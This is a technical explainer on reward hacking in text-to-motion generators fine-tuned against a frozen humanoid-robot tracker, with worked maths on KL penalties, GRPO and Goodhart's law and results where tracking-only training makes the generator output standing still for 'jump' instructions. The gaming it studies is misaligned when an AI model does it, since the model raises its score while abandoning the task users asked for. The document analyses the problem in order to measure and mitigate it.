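# Reward hacking in motion generators trained against a fixed robot controller

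## What is trained, what is held fixed, and what is the goal?

A text-to-motion generator turns a written instruction into a sequence of body poses. A second model, the tracker, drives a simulated or real body so that it follows those poses under gravity, friction and contact with the floor. Since 2024, several research groups have fine-tuned generators by rewarding movements that the tracker follows well, which makes the generator more likely to produce similar movements. This can make generated motions much easier for a robot to carry out, but it can also lead to reward hacking, in which the generator settles on movements that are easy to follow and no longer do what the instruction asked.

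Suppose the instruction is "squat down, then jump", and the body is a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Before fine-tuning, the generator outputs a deep squat and a leap. The tracker tries to make the robot copy them, but the robot falls on landing and the score is zero. After fine-tuning, the generator responds to the same instruction with a motion of someone standing still, arms at their sides. The robot follows this motion almost exactly without falling, so the score is perfect, although the robot never squats or jumps. The prompt is an illustration, but the generator in *RL from Physical Feedback* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did mostly produce standing when it was trained on the tracking reward alone.

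### From the sentence to the score

The generator takes the sentence as input. Diffusion generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a motion remains. Other generators use the methods of language models. Yue and colleagues extended the vocabulary of LLaMA2-7B, an open language model, with codes that each stand for a pattern of body movement, so that the model generates a motion the way it generates text. Both kinds of generator output the reference motion, which the tracker has to follow. Sampling is random, so the same sentence yields a different motion on each draw.

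The reference motion usually describes a human body, which differs from a humanoid robot's in bone length, joint range, body shape, mass distribution and actuation (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025, *Retargeting Matters*). Engineers therefore adapt the motion to the robot's skeleton, a step called retargeting. Copying the joint angles across works badly because the feet end up above the floor, below it, or sliding along it. Most methods solve an optimisation problem instead. Yue and colleagues start from SMPL, a standard mathematical model of the human body with separate sets of numbers for shape and pose. They adjust the shape until the human figure lines up with the robot at 14 matched points, from the pelvis to the hands and head. Then they hold the shape constant and adjust the pose to shrink the remaining distances.

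Retargeting also introduces faults. *From Video to Vision* (2026) lists foot sliding, penetration and self-collision as risks when a method handles body proportions and contacts badly. *ReActor* (2026), which moves retargeting into a physics simulator, measures such faults, for example by the share of frames in which the body sinks more than a centimetre into the ground or the mean speed of feet that should be planted.

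Araújo and colleagues measured how retargeting faults affect tracking. They retargeted 21 recorded sequences to the G1 with several methods, trained a separate tracker for each result and counted how often the robot reached the end of the sequence. Most motions could still be tracked, but feet in the floor, limbs passing through each other and sudden spikes in velocity made some hard or impossible to learn. The team also asked people which of two retargeted clips looked closer to the human original, partly because retargeting may produce a motion that is easier or harder to track than the intended movement. So the concern that an easy motion will pass for a faithful one arises even before anyone trains a generator on the tracker's results.

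Not every system needs this step at run time. Some generators learn from data already retargeted to the robot, so they output robot poses directly. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) passes the generator's internal representation to the control policy instead of an explicit motion.

The next component is the tracker, a neural network that takes the robot's current state and the upcoming part of the reference motion and outputs a target position for each joint. In Yue and colleagues' system, it controls 23 joints and runs 50 times a second on the real robot. They trained it in two stages. First, a teacher network learned to follow recorded human motions in simulation, with access to information a real robot cannot observe, such as exact friction coefficients. Then a student network learned to copy the teacher using observations available on a real robot. They then froze the tracker, meaning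 its weights do not change while the generator trains.

A physics simulator computes what the body does under the tracker's commands. The result is the executed motion, and it is never quite the reference motion. Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMoDPO*, write X for the reference motion and X′ = T(X) for the executed one, where T stands for the tracker and the simulator together. They measure the correction that physics forces on the motion as

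Δ(X) = ‖X′ − X‖²

The controller makes only small corrections to a physically feasible motion, but when a motion is impossible, the controller alters it badly or the robot falls. Reference and executed motions differ systematically. In *GENTRACK*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish retargeted reference motion from executed motion, and it did so almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996 (0.5 is guessing).

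The score comes last. Yue and colleagues' tracking reward is 1 if the robot stays balanced and close to the reference until the end, and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues use −Δ(X), so a smaller correction gives a higher reward. An update rule then changes only the generator's weights before the next round begins. The retargeting procedure, the tracker and the simulator stay fixed, so apart from chance in sampling, a rising score can only come from different reference motions.

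### Why the tracker became the judge

Motion generators learn from recordings of people, and their training objective rewards resemblance to those recordings without accounting for physics. A recording also shows only what was possible for one body in one room. *Robot Motion Diffusion Model* (Serifi, Grandia and colleagues, 2024) used a two-legged robot 84 centimetres tall. Before fine-tuning, the generator produced a motion in which the robot sat in mid-air, because the dataset contains people sitting on chairs. It also produced a kick that was too high and strong for the robot to keep its balance, and a hand raise in which the arm hit the head.

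Serifi and colleagues also trained a small network to predict how well their tracker would follow a given motion, with higher scores meaning better tracking. The retargeted human recordings averaged 6.8, while the ordinary generator's output averaged 8.7. They attribute the difference to noise and retargeting faults in the recordings, which the generator smooths over. Whatever the cause, by this measure the tracker follows generated motion better than recorded human motion, which matters for any method that uses recordings to prevent reward hacking.

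Zhang and colleagues argue that hand-written penalties for faults like sliding feet or floating bodies miss the faults nobody wrote down, such as a centre of mass that lies outside the support of the feet. Ling and colleagues add that a clip can look well formed in every frame and still fail when the contacts change, and that the result depends on the particular controller. Running the tracker directly tests whether that tracker can follow the motion, but it requires long simulations, and the gradients are either missing or too poorly behaved to train on.

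Researchers used trackers to correct generated motions before they began training generators against trackers. *PhysDiff* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2022) puts the tracker inside the sampling process of a diffusion generator and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. At chosen denoising steps, the tracker imitates the half-finished motion in a simulator, and denoising continues from the simulated result. On HumanML3D, a dataset of 14,616 recorded motions with written descriptions, this cut the summed error from ground penetration, floating and foot sliding from 31.6 to 4.1 millimetres for one generator. More simulated steps kept reducing the physical error, but realism and agreement with the text improved only up to a point and then got worse. Yuan and colleagues settled on four simulated steps out of 50. They guessed that early in denoising the motion is close to the dataset average,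 with little body movement, and that simulating it pushes it further from real data. A trade-off between obeying physics and moving like a person therefore appeared without any reward training. The method also took 51.6 seconds to generate a single motion instead of 19.6, and the tracker could apply artificial helper forces to the body. When Serifi and colleagues tried a one-step version without those forces, the share of motions that retrieved the right text among the top three fell from 0.68 to 0.48.

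Later work moved the physics out of sampling. *SimDiff* (2025) trains on motions from many simulated conditions and needs no simulator while it generates. Serifi and colleagues began the line of work covered here in 2024. They froze a tracker, trained the predictor of its reward described above, and fine-tuned the generator to raise the predicted reward. In 2025, Yue and colleagues replaced the predictor with the tracker's actual results. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues turned those results into preferences, and Ling and colleagues trained the tracker as well. *BeyondMimic* (2025) describes an alternative in which some groups avoid the gap between planning and control by training a single policy that maps the robot's state directly to actions.

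### Two ways to update the generator

Most of the experiments that follow use one of two update methods. Both need only a score for each finished motion, so they work even though engineers cannot differentiate through the simulator.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several samples for one prompt. The generator produces a group of motions for the same sentence, 20 of them in Yue and colleagues' settings, and each receives a reward r. The method then works out how far each motion lies above or below its group:

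A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes motions with a positive A more probable and motions with a negative A less probable. Suppose 5 of 20 attempts at "squat down, then jump" end with the robot on its feet. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an A of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 20 succeed or all 20 fail, every A is zero and that sentence contributes no reward signal in that round. Two mechanisms limit how much the generator changes. Clipping removes the incentive to move a motion's probability too far in one update, and a KL penalty grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of the original generator.

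Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs, one better and one worse. Zhang and colleagues draw 12 motions per sentence, let the tracker execute each one, score the executed motions, and pick a winner W and a loser L. If p is the probability that the current generator gives a motion and p₀ the probability under a fixed earlier copy, the standard loss is

−log σ( β · [ log p(W)/p₀(W) − log p(L)/p₀(L) ] )

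where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the copy holds the generator back. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. (Diffusion generators do not give exact probabilities, so in practice differences in denoising error stand in for them.) The scores belong to the executed motions, but the pair consists of reference motions, since those are what the generator produced. After each round of training the team can draw fresh samples and build new pairs.

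The group method uses the size of each reward, while the pairwise method uses only which attempt scored higher. In both, the score is the only information about whether a motion matches the sentence. If three of the five successful attempts above barely left the ground, an all-or-nothing tracking reward reinforces them as much as the two real jumps.

### The goal and the score

The goal is to generate motion that matches the text and that the robot can execute. The tracking reward measures only how well the robot executes the motion. Its error term, ‖X′ − X‖², compares the robot's motion X′ with the generator's own output X and doesn't include the text. If the generated motion is standing still and the robot stands still, Δ is close to zero, whatever the text asked for.

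Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal. The model does not need to intend or understand this, because the update rule makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score well for the wrong reason. A robot that attempts the jump and falls is an ordinary failure, because it scores poorly and misses the goal. A robot that stands still instead is a case of reward hacking, because it scores well without jumping. In this setting, the usual symptom is drift from the text, meaning that the motion matches the instruction less closely. Not all change is drift, though, since a robot with weak knees may have to squat less deeply than a person would, and a generator that learns this is arguably working as intended.

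### How researchers measure both

Measures of agreement with the text use a text-motion scorer, a pair of encoders trained to place sentences and motions in one space, with matching pairs close together. R@k is the share of cases in which the right match is among the top k retrieved. Serifi and colleagues rank the true description against 31 random ones and report R@3, so guessing would score about 0.09. Recorded motions scored 0.70. Multimodal distance is the average distance in the shared space between a motion and its own text.

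FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares whole collections. It fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of the real motions and another to those of the generated ones, with means μ and covariances Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

FID does not depend on the text prompts. A generator could have an excellent FID even if it produced a realistic walk for every jump prompt and a realistic jump for every walk prompt.

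The tracking measures compare the executed motion with the reference. Yue and colleagues count a failure when the average deviation exceeds half a metre at any moment or the body pitches past a set angle. Their joint error is the mean difference in joint angles, in radians, and their keypoint error is the mean distance between matching points on the body, in metres. Yue and colleagues abbreviate the joint error as MPJPE, but Ling and colleagues use that abbreviation for a position error in millimetres, so the two figures are not comparable. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures how smooth the executed motion is.

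| Measure | Better | What a robot standing still would score on "squat down, then jump" |
|---|---|---|
| R@k | higher | poor |
| Multimodal distance | lower | poor |
| FID | lower | barely affected by one case; poor if the generator stands still for most prompts |
| Tracking success | higher | excellent |
| Joint and keypoint error | lower | excellent |
| Jerk | lower | excellent |

Absolute scores are hard to compare between papers because each team uses its own scorer and test set. Recorded human motion reaches an R@1 of only 0.29 on one of Yue and colleagues' test sets and 0.37 on the other, but 0.67 in Zhang and colleagues' main test, even after the tracker has executed it. It is more useful to compare a generator with the ground-truth motion, the recorded movement that the dataset pairs with the text, under the same scorer. Teams also score different motions: Yue and colleagues apply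 the text measures to the generator's output, while Zhang and colleagues apply them to what the body then did. The second choice is stricter, and physics alone worsens the scores under it. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, recorded human motions have an FID of 34 after passing through the tracker, compared with 49 for the generator before fine-tuning.

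## Why does optimising for the controller pull motions away from the text?

A tracking reward r(X) depends only on the motion X and how the tracker and simulator handle it, not on the sentence. If the objective includes nothing else, the best policy for every sentence is to put all the probability on whichever X has the highest r. If one motion has a higher reward than all the others, the ideal generator outputs that motion whether the instruction was to jump, wave or lie down.

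### Which motions score highest

Under the squared-error reward of Zhang and colleagues, standing still scores close to the maximum of zero, because a balanced robot that only has to hold its pose needs hardly any correction. Larger movements usually cost more, and a simplified tracker shows why. Suppose it copies the reference perfectly but τ seconds late. At each moment the error is roughly τ times the velocity of the movement, so over the whole clip

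‖X′ − X‖² ≈ τ² · Σ ‖velocity‖²

Halving the size of every movement without changing its tempo cuts the penalty to a quarter, and stopping removes it. Real trackers have faults besides lateness, but if a tracker's error grows with speed, the penalty also falls as a full jump shrinks to a smaller one, then to a bob at the knees, then to standing. Ling and colleagues warn that physical reward alone can favour slow, low-amplitude motions, and Zhang and colleagues added task rewards partly to prevent "static motion".

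The pass-or-fail reward of Yue and colleagues gives a score of 1 to every motion that the robot completes within the limits, so a successful jump scores the same as standing still. Standing still has a higher expected reward only when the jump might fail. The reward can also count a jump as a success when the robot's feet never leave the floor, because if the reference rises 30 centimetres, the average deviation can stay below the half-metre threshold.

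*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "compression" for this kind of loss, in which an evaluator gives different behaviours the same score, so quality can fall without the score changing. In its example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument earn equal marks. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that compression does not prove that hacking must occur, since a single number can still rank outputs correctly for a particular task. The harm occurs when information is missing and an optimiser can exploit its absence.

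Ling and colleagues use a finer score, which training pushes down:

S = (1 − c) + [e₁]₂ + [e₂/0.5]₂ + 0.5·[e₃/0.5]₂ + 2·fall

Here c is the fraction of the motion that the robot completed, e₁ is the largest joint error in radians, e₂ is the mean error in the path of the robot's root (its pelvis) in metres, and e₃ is the error in the root's displacement. The fall term is 1 if the robot falls unexpectedly, and [x]₂ caps x at 2, so S runs from 0 to 8. If the robot completes a jump with errors of 0.5 radians, 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres, the score is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. Standing still with a tenth of each error scores 0.08. The extra terms measure execution in more detail, but none of them involves the text. Ling and colleagues deliberately kept their text measures out of the reward and used a KL penalty and repeated training on the original text-motion pairs to limit drift.

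### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty brings the sentence back in indirectly, because the original generator's output did depend on it. Let p₀(X) be the probability that the original generator gives a motion for this sentence, p(X) the probability after fine-tuning, and b the weight of the penalty. Training now maximises

Σ p(X)·r(X) − b · Σ p(X)·log( p(X)/p₀(X) )

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to p(X) and set the result to zero:

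r(X) − b·( log( p(X)/p₀(X) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for p(X) gives

p*(X) = p₀(X) · exp( r(X)/b ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is the original distribution, tilted exponentially towards high reward. The form is old. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats p₀ as a prior and exp(r/b) as evidence. For a motion generator, that makes the prior the only factor that depends on the text, while the evidence concerns only how easily the tracker can follow the motion.

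In an example with invented numbers, the original generator responds to the jump instruction with a faithful jump with probability 0.60, a small hop with probability 0.35 and standing with probability 0.05. The tracking rewards for these motions are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and their scores for fit to the text are 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively.

| Setting | Jump | Hop | Standing | Mean tracking reward | Mean text fit |
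|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| b = 1 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| b = 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| b = 0.1, text fit added to the reward | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The odds between any two motions explain the pattern, because Z cancels:

p*(A)/p*(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) · exp( (r(A) − r(B))/b )

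As b shrinks, the hop overtakes the jump at about 0.74, and standing overtakes the jump at 0.24 and the hop at 0.10. The jump is therefore replaced first by a hop, which is a smaller jump, and only later by standing, so someone who looks only for motionless robots may miss the early part of the drift. Only the ratio of reward to b matters, so multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing b by ten. A penalty weight from one system therefore means little in another with a different reward.

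Adding the text fit to the reward raises the totals to 1.4 for the jump, 1.3 for the hop and 1.0 for standing, so the jump has the highest total. But the mean tracking reward drops to 0.47, below the original generator's 0.57, so the robot would follow the motions less well than before fine-tuning. Standing has the highest total when the weight on the text fit is below 0.4, the hop when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the jump when it is above 0.8.

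Suppose the tracking reward is pass-or-fail and the three rewards are success rates, so that 40% of jumps, 80% of hops and every attempt at standing succeed. If the generator can only choose among the three kinds of motion, the table still applies. If it can also learn which individual jumps succeed, the formula multiplies the probability of every successful motion by the same factor. Even as b approaches zero, the successes then keep their original proportions of 42% jumps, 49% hops and 9% standing. The exact optimum would therefore not be mostly standing, yet Yue and colleagues' generator mostly produced standing when trained on tracking alone. Perhaps it could not distinguish successful jumps from failed ones, or standing already made up many of its early successes, or training ended far from the penalised optimum. The last is plausible in general, because practical methods such as GRPO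 only approximate the objective behind the formula, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

### The same pull in a single training step

Suppose GRPO draws eight motions for the jump instruction: five jumps, two hops and one in which the figure stands still. The robot falls on all five jumps and one of the hops. A quarter of the attempts succeed, as in the earlier example with 20 samples, so each success again has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58.

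Standing still therefore gets +1.73, the same as a perfect jump would have got. The five jumps get −0.58 each, including any that failed only at the landing. The update makes standing still and the successful hop more likely and the five jumps less likely.

Over many groups, a kind of motion gains probability when its success rate exceeds the generator's current average. With the success rates above, the average starts at 0.57, so jumps become less likely while hops and standing become more likely. This raises the average, and once it passes 0.8, hops become less likely too. In an idealised version without a penalty, each probability p changes at a rate p·(r − average), and after a training time t the distribution is p₀(X)·exp(t·r(X)), normalised. This is the tilting formula with t in place of 1/b, so training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

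Once all eight samples show standing and all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, so the reward cannot bring the jump back and only the KL penalty still pulls towards it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses the term amplification for when optimisation makes rare errors that score well common. In the three-motion example, standing goes from one output in twenty to about half of outputs at b = 0.1.

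### When the pull is harmless

Let s(X) be any measure of what the designers want. As the penalty weakens, the tilted distribution changes the average of s at the rate

d(mean of s) / d(1/b) = Cov(r, s)

with the covariance over the motions that the generator produces at that point. If the motions that track better also fit the text better, optimisation improves both. In the three-motion example the covariance between tracking reward and text fit is −0.06 at the outset, a correlation of −0.99, so even the first bit of optimisation costs agreement with the text.

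The start of training often looks better than that. Yue and colleagues' robot could complete only 43% of the original generator's motions on one test set, and a fall rarely matches the text. In a second invented example, let s be 1 if the executed motion matches the text and 0 otherwise. Half of the samples are flawed jumps that make the robot fall, with r = 0 and s = 0. Another 45% are clean jumps, with r = 0.9 and s = 1. The remaining 5% are standing, with r = 1 and s = 0.

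Optimisation now helps at first, because it removes the falls. At b = 0.2, clean jumps have risen from 45% to 84% of the output. After that, the small advantage of standing over jumping starts to matter, and clean jumps drop to 55% at b = 0.05 and 6% at b = 0.02. The decline begins when the average tracking reward passes 0.9, the jump's score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier reinforcement-learning experiments, where the true and measured rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the measured one kept rising. An improvement in text agreement early in training is therefore weak evidence that more training is safe.

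Optimisation is harmless when ease of tracking and fit to the text rise together over all the motions that the generator can reach, as they do for "stand still". The same may be true of "walk forward" if the main faults are sliding feet and jitter, and if the generator almost never produces standing for that prompt. Tilting only rescales probabilities, so a motion with probability zero stays at zero. A small probability can still grow a lot, because at b = 0.01 a reward 0.1 higher than another motion's multiplies the odds relative to that motion by about 22,000.

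### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if some change to the generator raises one return and lowers the other. In the three-motion example, comparing a generator that always jumps with one that always stands is enough to show that tracking reward and text fit are hackable.

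A reward can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning only two of them is unhackable, because no plan that scores better under it cleans fewer rooms in total. A reward for cleaning only one is hackable, because cleaning that room scores higher than cleaning the other two. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. A tracking reward omits the entire instruction, so it fails this test badly.

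Skalse and colleagues also proved that over all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. The proofs cover finite decision problems rather than motion generators, but a generator whose probabilities can shift slightly in any direction resembles the set of all stochastic policies much more than a finite set. The paper concludes that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation.

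The definition is strict, and it does not predict how harmful the result will be. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance (2026)* similarly argues that knowing two rewards are hackable does not reveal whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. For a tracking reward, then, hackability establishes that drift is possible, but whether it happens depends on the starting probabilities and the strength of optimisation.

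*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the starting policy achieved. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the goal is short commutes, and the two agree under ordinary driving. After optimisation, the self-driving cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them stand still. The true reward falls from about −2,280 to −57,380.

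Under this definition, only the first of the two invented cases involves a hackable proxy. With the flawed jumps included, the tracking reward correlates with the goal at 0.88, yet its optimum is to stand still every time. In the three-motion example the correlation is negative, so the tracking reward was never a reasonable proxy for text fit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. But it excludes some failures that most people would call reward hacking, and the same collapse to standing could count as reward hacking for one sentence and not for another.

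Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee. If ρ is the correlation, σ a standard deviation under the starting policy, and χ² = Σ p²/p₀ − 1 a measure of how far the new distribution has moved, then

gain in goal / σ_goal ≥ (1/ρ) · [ gain in proxy / σ_proxy − √( (1 − ρ²)·χ² ) ]

In the case with falls, suppose fine-tuning turns most of the falls into clean jumps and leaves the share of standing unchanged, giving 10% falls, 85% jumps and 5% standing. The proxy gain is 0.79 standard deviations and the movement term is 0.38, so the bound guarantees that the goal improves by at least 0.46 standard deviations. The actual improvement is 0.80. If the generator always stands instead, the proxy gain rises to 1.20, but the movement term is 2.04 and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. The theorem thus predicts that moderate fine-tuning can improve the goal when tracking and the goal start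 out well correlated, but it gives no guarantee when they don't. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this by training against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies. A pure tracking reward would not belong to such a set for sentences where the easy motions are the wrong ones.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, two of which matter most here. In the extremal mechanism, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the measure and the goal correlate. This fits the case with falls. Among typical samples, good tracking indicates a usable jump, but the highest tracking scores indicate standing.

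In the adversarial version of Goodhart's law, someone or something games the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the term for a policy that manipulates its reward, and states that this was not expected of the models it studied. A motion generator has no such strategy, but when training reinforces motions that happen to exploit a weakness in the tracker, the outcome can look much the same.

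Regressional Goodhart is milder. When the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, the best-scoring samples score well partly because of other factors, including luck. If Zhang and colleagues pick the best of 12 attempts by tracking alone, the chosen motion's fit to the text should not collapse, but it should improve less than its tracking does. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal share a cause, and changing one does not change the other. For instance, a generator may produce smoother and more accurate motions for sentences that are common in its training data. In that case, making every motion smoother would not make any of them more accurate.

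How much over-optimising a reward harms the goal may depend on rare cases where the two differ widely. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Their results concern the limit of heavy optimisation, and tracking rewards have a ceiling, so the results apply only loosely here. Even so, an average correlation between tracking and text fit gives little information about text fit among the best-tracked motions, which are the ones that training selects.

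### Easy motions and simulator quirks

A generator can raise its tracking reward in two undesirable ways. It can produce motions that any competent tracker can follow easily, such as standing, slow walking or smaller gestures. Or it can exploit the quirks of one tracker or simulator, for example by touching the floor in a way that works only with that simulator's contact model. Skalse and colleagues cite an extreme case of the second kind, in which a simulated runner learned a cartwheel that exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

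Running the same motions in a different simulator or with a different tracker helps to separate them, because easy motions stay easy and quirks tend to disappear. Yue and colleagues trained their generators in one simulator, IsaacGym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, whose physics they consider closer to reality. These are the success rates on their two test sets, CMU and AMASS, both collections of recorded human motion:

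| Generator | CMU, IsaacGym | CMU, MuJoCo | AMASS, IsaacGym | AMASS, MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Tracking reward only | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Tracking reward and text score | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The generator that learned to stand loses almost nothing in the new simulator, which clearly suggests that its motions are easy. The version with a text score loses more than a quarter of its successes on AMASS and more than a third on CMU. It may have adapted to IsaacGym's physics, or it may attempt harder movements, on which a small difference in friction can make the robot fall. The original generator's success rate on CMU stays at 0.43, which is some evidence for adaptation, but its successes may have been mostly easy motions that would work in either simulator. Comparing the two simulators on equally difficult motions would show which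 explanation is right.

Ling and colleagues' results show the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned a generator only on samples that one frozen tracker, ProtoMotions, could follow. Success rose from 92.6% to 97.0%, while R@1 barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.771. They attribute the rise to conformity with ProtoMotions' biases and to a collapse towards easy motions. But they measured success with SONIC, a tracker not used for the filtering, so the gain is better evidence of easier motions than of conformity with ProtoMotions' biases.

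This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Testing with a second tracker can expose a quirk, but standing still will always pass that test. A text-motion scorer can detect standing still, but it may give the top score to a recognisable jump that works only because of a simulator fault.

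## What happens when being easy to track is the only reward?

Yue and colleagues fine-tuned one generator with several rewards. The version that received only the pass-or-fail tracking reward learned to stand. The robot could follow at least 90% of its motions in both simulators, but their agreement with the text fell most of the way to chance.

### The experiment

The generator was first trained on MotionX, a collection of 81,082 motions that mixes motion capture with lower-quality estimates from video. For fine-tuning, Yue and colleagues used two of its subsets, CMU (5,458 sequences) and AMASS (13,145 sequences), which consist entirely of motion capture.

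The full method adds an alignment reward, with a weight of 2 against 10 for tracking. One variant of this reward measures how close the generated motion is to the recorded motion for the same instruction, and the other measures how close it is to the text. To test tracking as the only reward, the team removed the alignment reward. They also trained two generators by ordinary supervised learning, one on all the recordings and the other only on those the tracker could follow well.

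Each success cell gives the rate in IsaacGym first and in MuJoCo second:

| Generator | CMU R@1 | CMU FID | CMU success | AMASS R@1 | AMASS FID | AMASS success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 2.35 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.22 | 1.79 | 0.48 / 0.45 |
| Supervised, all recordings | 0.25 | 3.18 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.37 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Supervised, trackable recordings | 0.19 | 4.11 | 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.24 | 3.10 | 0.51 / 0.46 |
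| Tracking reward only | 0.09 | 32.53 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.07 | 41.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Tracking reward and closeness to recorded motion | 0.26 | 3.61 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.28 | 3.34 | 0.92 / 0.63 |
| Recorded motion itself | 0.29 | – | – | 0.37 | – | – |

For comparison with the R@1 of 0.09, guessing gives about 0.03 when there are 32 candidates, as in the test that Serifi and colleagues used. If Yue and colleagues also used 32, the original generator had 81% of recorded motion's advantage over guessing on CMU and 56% on AMASS. With the tracking reward alone, these fell to 23% and 11%. The version tied to recorded motion reached 88% and 73%.

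FID rose 14-fold on CMU and 23-fold on AMASS, so the whole collection of motions had changed. If the generator had only matched motions to the wrong instructions, FID would have stayed low. Yue and colleagues show examples of the standing motions but do not count them. Some of the remaining agreement with the text probably comes from instructions that ask for little movement.

The tracking errors are less consistent. In MuJoCo, the average position error of points on the body fell from 0.88 to 0.19 metres on CMU. But the joint error in IsaacGym only fell from 0.19 to 0.18 radians, or about ten degrees. A robot that only has to hold a pose should do better. Perhaps it balances in a slightly different pose from the reference, and this constant offset counts as much as an error made while moving. Joint error would have been a poor warning sign, because it hardly changed when the generator collapsed.

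Removing the tracking reward and keeping only the alignment reward lowered success on CMU to 0.32 in IsaacGym and 0.24 in MuJoCo, both below the original generator. Supervised training on all the recordings also made the motions harder to follow. On AMASS, it raised R@1 from 0.22 to 0.28 but lowered success from 0.48 to 0.40. This fits Serifi and colleagues' earlier finding that their tracker followed generated motion better than recorded motion. It also suggests that alignment and ease of tracking conflict in this system, at least for some instructions, so rewarding one can be expected to worsen the other somewhat.

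### Testing in a second simulator

A second simulator can expose motions that exploit quirks of the first, but here it ranked the worse generator higher. In MuJoCo, the generator that had learned to stand succeeded 90% of the time on CMU and 99% on AMASS, compared with 75% and 63% for the version tied to recorded motion.

The standing generator also lost almost nothing in the move to MuJoCo, while the tied version lost 20 points on CMU and 29 on AMASS. A team that picked its generator by success in MuJoCo, or by how little it lost in the transfer, would have picked the one that ignores the text. A trial on the real robot, scored by whether it stays up and follows the reference, would probably have led to the same choice.

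Yue and colleagues report text matching and tracking success separately, so we don't know how many motions achieve both. If the two were independent, we could multiply R@1, the share of motions that retrieve the right text first, by the success rate in MuJoCo. On CMU, this would give a combined rate of 0.08 for the standing generator, 0.10 for the original and 0.20 for the tied version. They probably aren't independent, since a simple instruction may be easier both to match and to carry out. Even without assuming independence, the combined rate can't exceed R@1, which is 0.09 for the standing generator.

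### Training only on motions the tracker can follow

Training the supervised generator on trackable recordings also favored motions that are easy to track, but less strongly. On CMU, its success in IsaacGym rose from the original 0.43 to 0.57, while R@1 fell from 0.24 to 0.19. On AMASS, success rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, and R@1 rose slightly, from 0.22 to 0.24.

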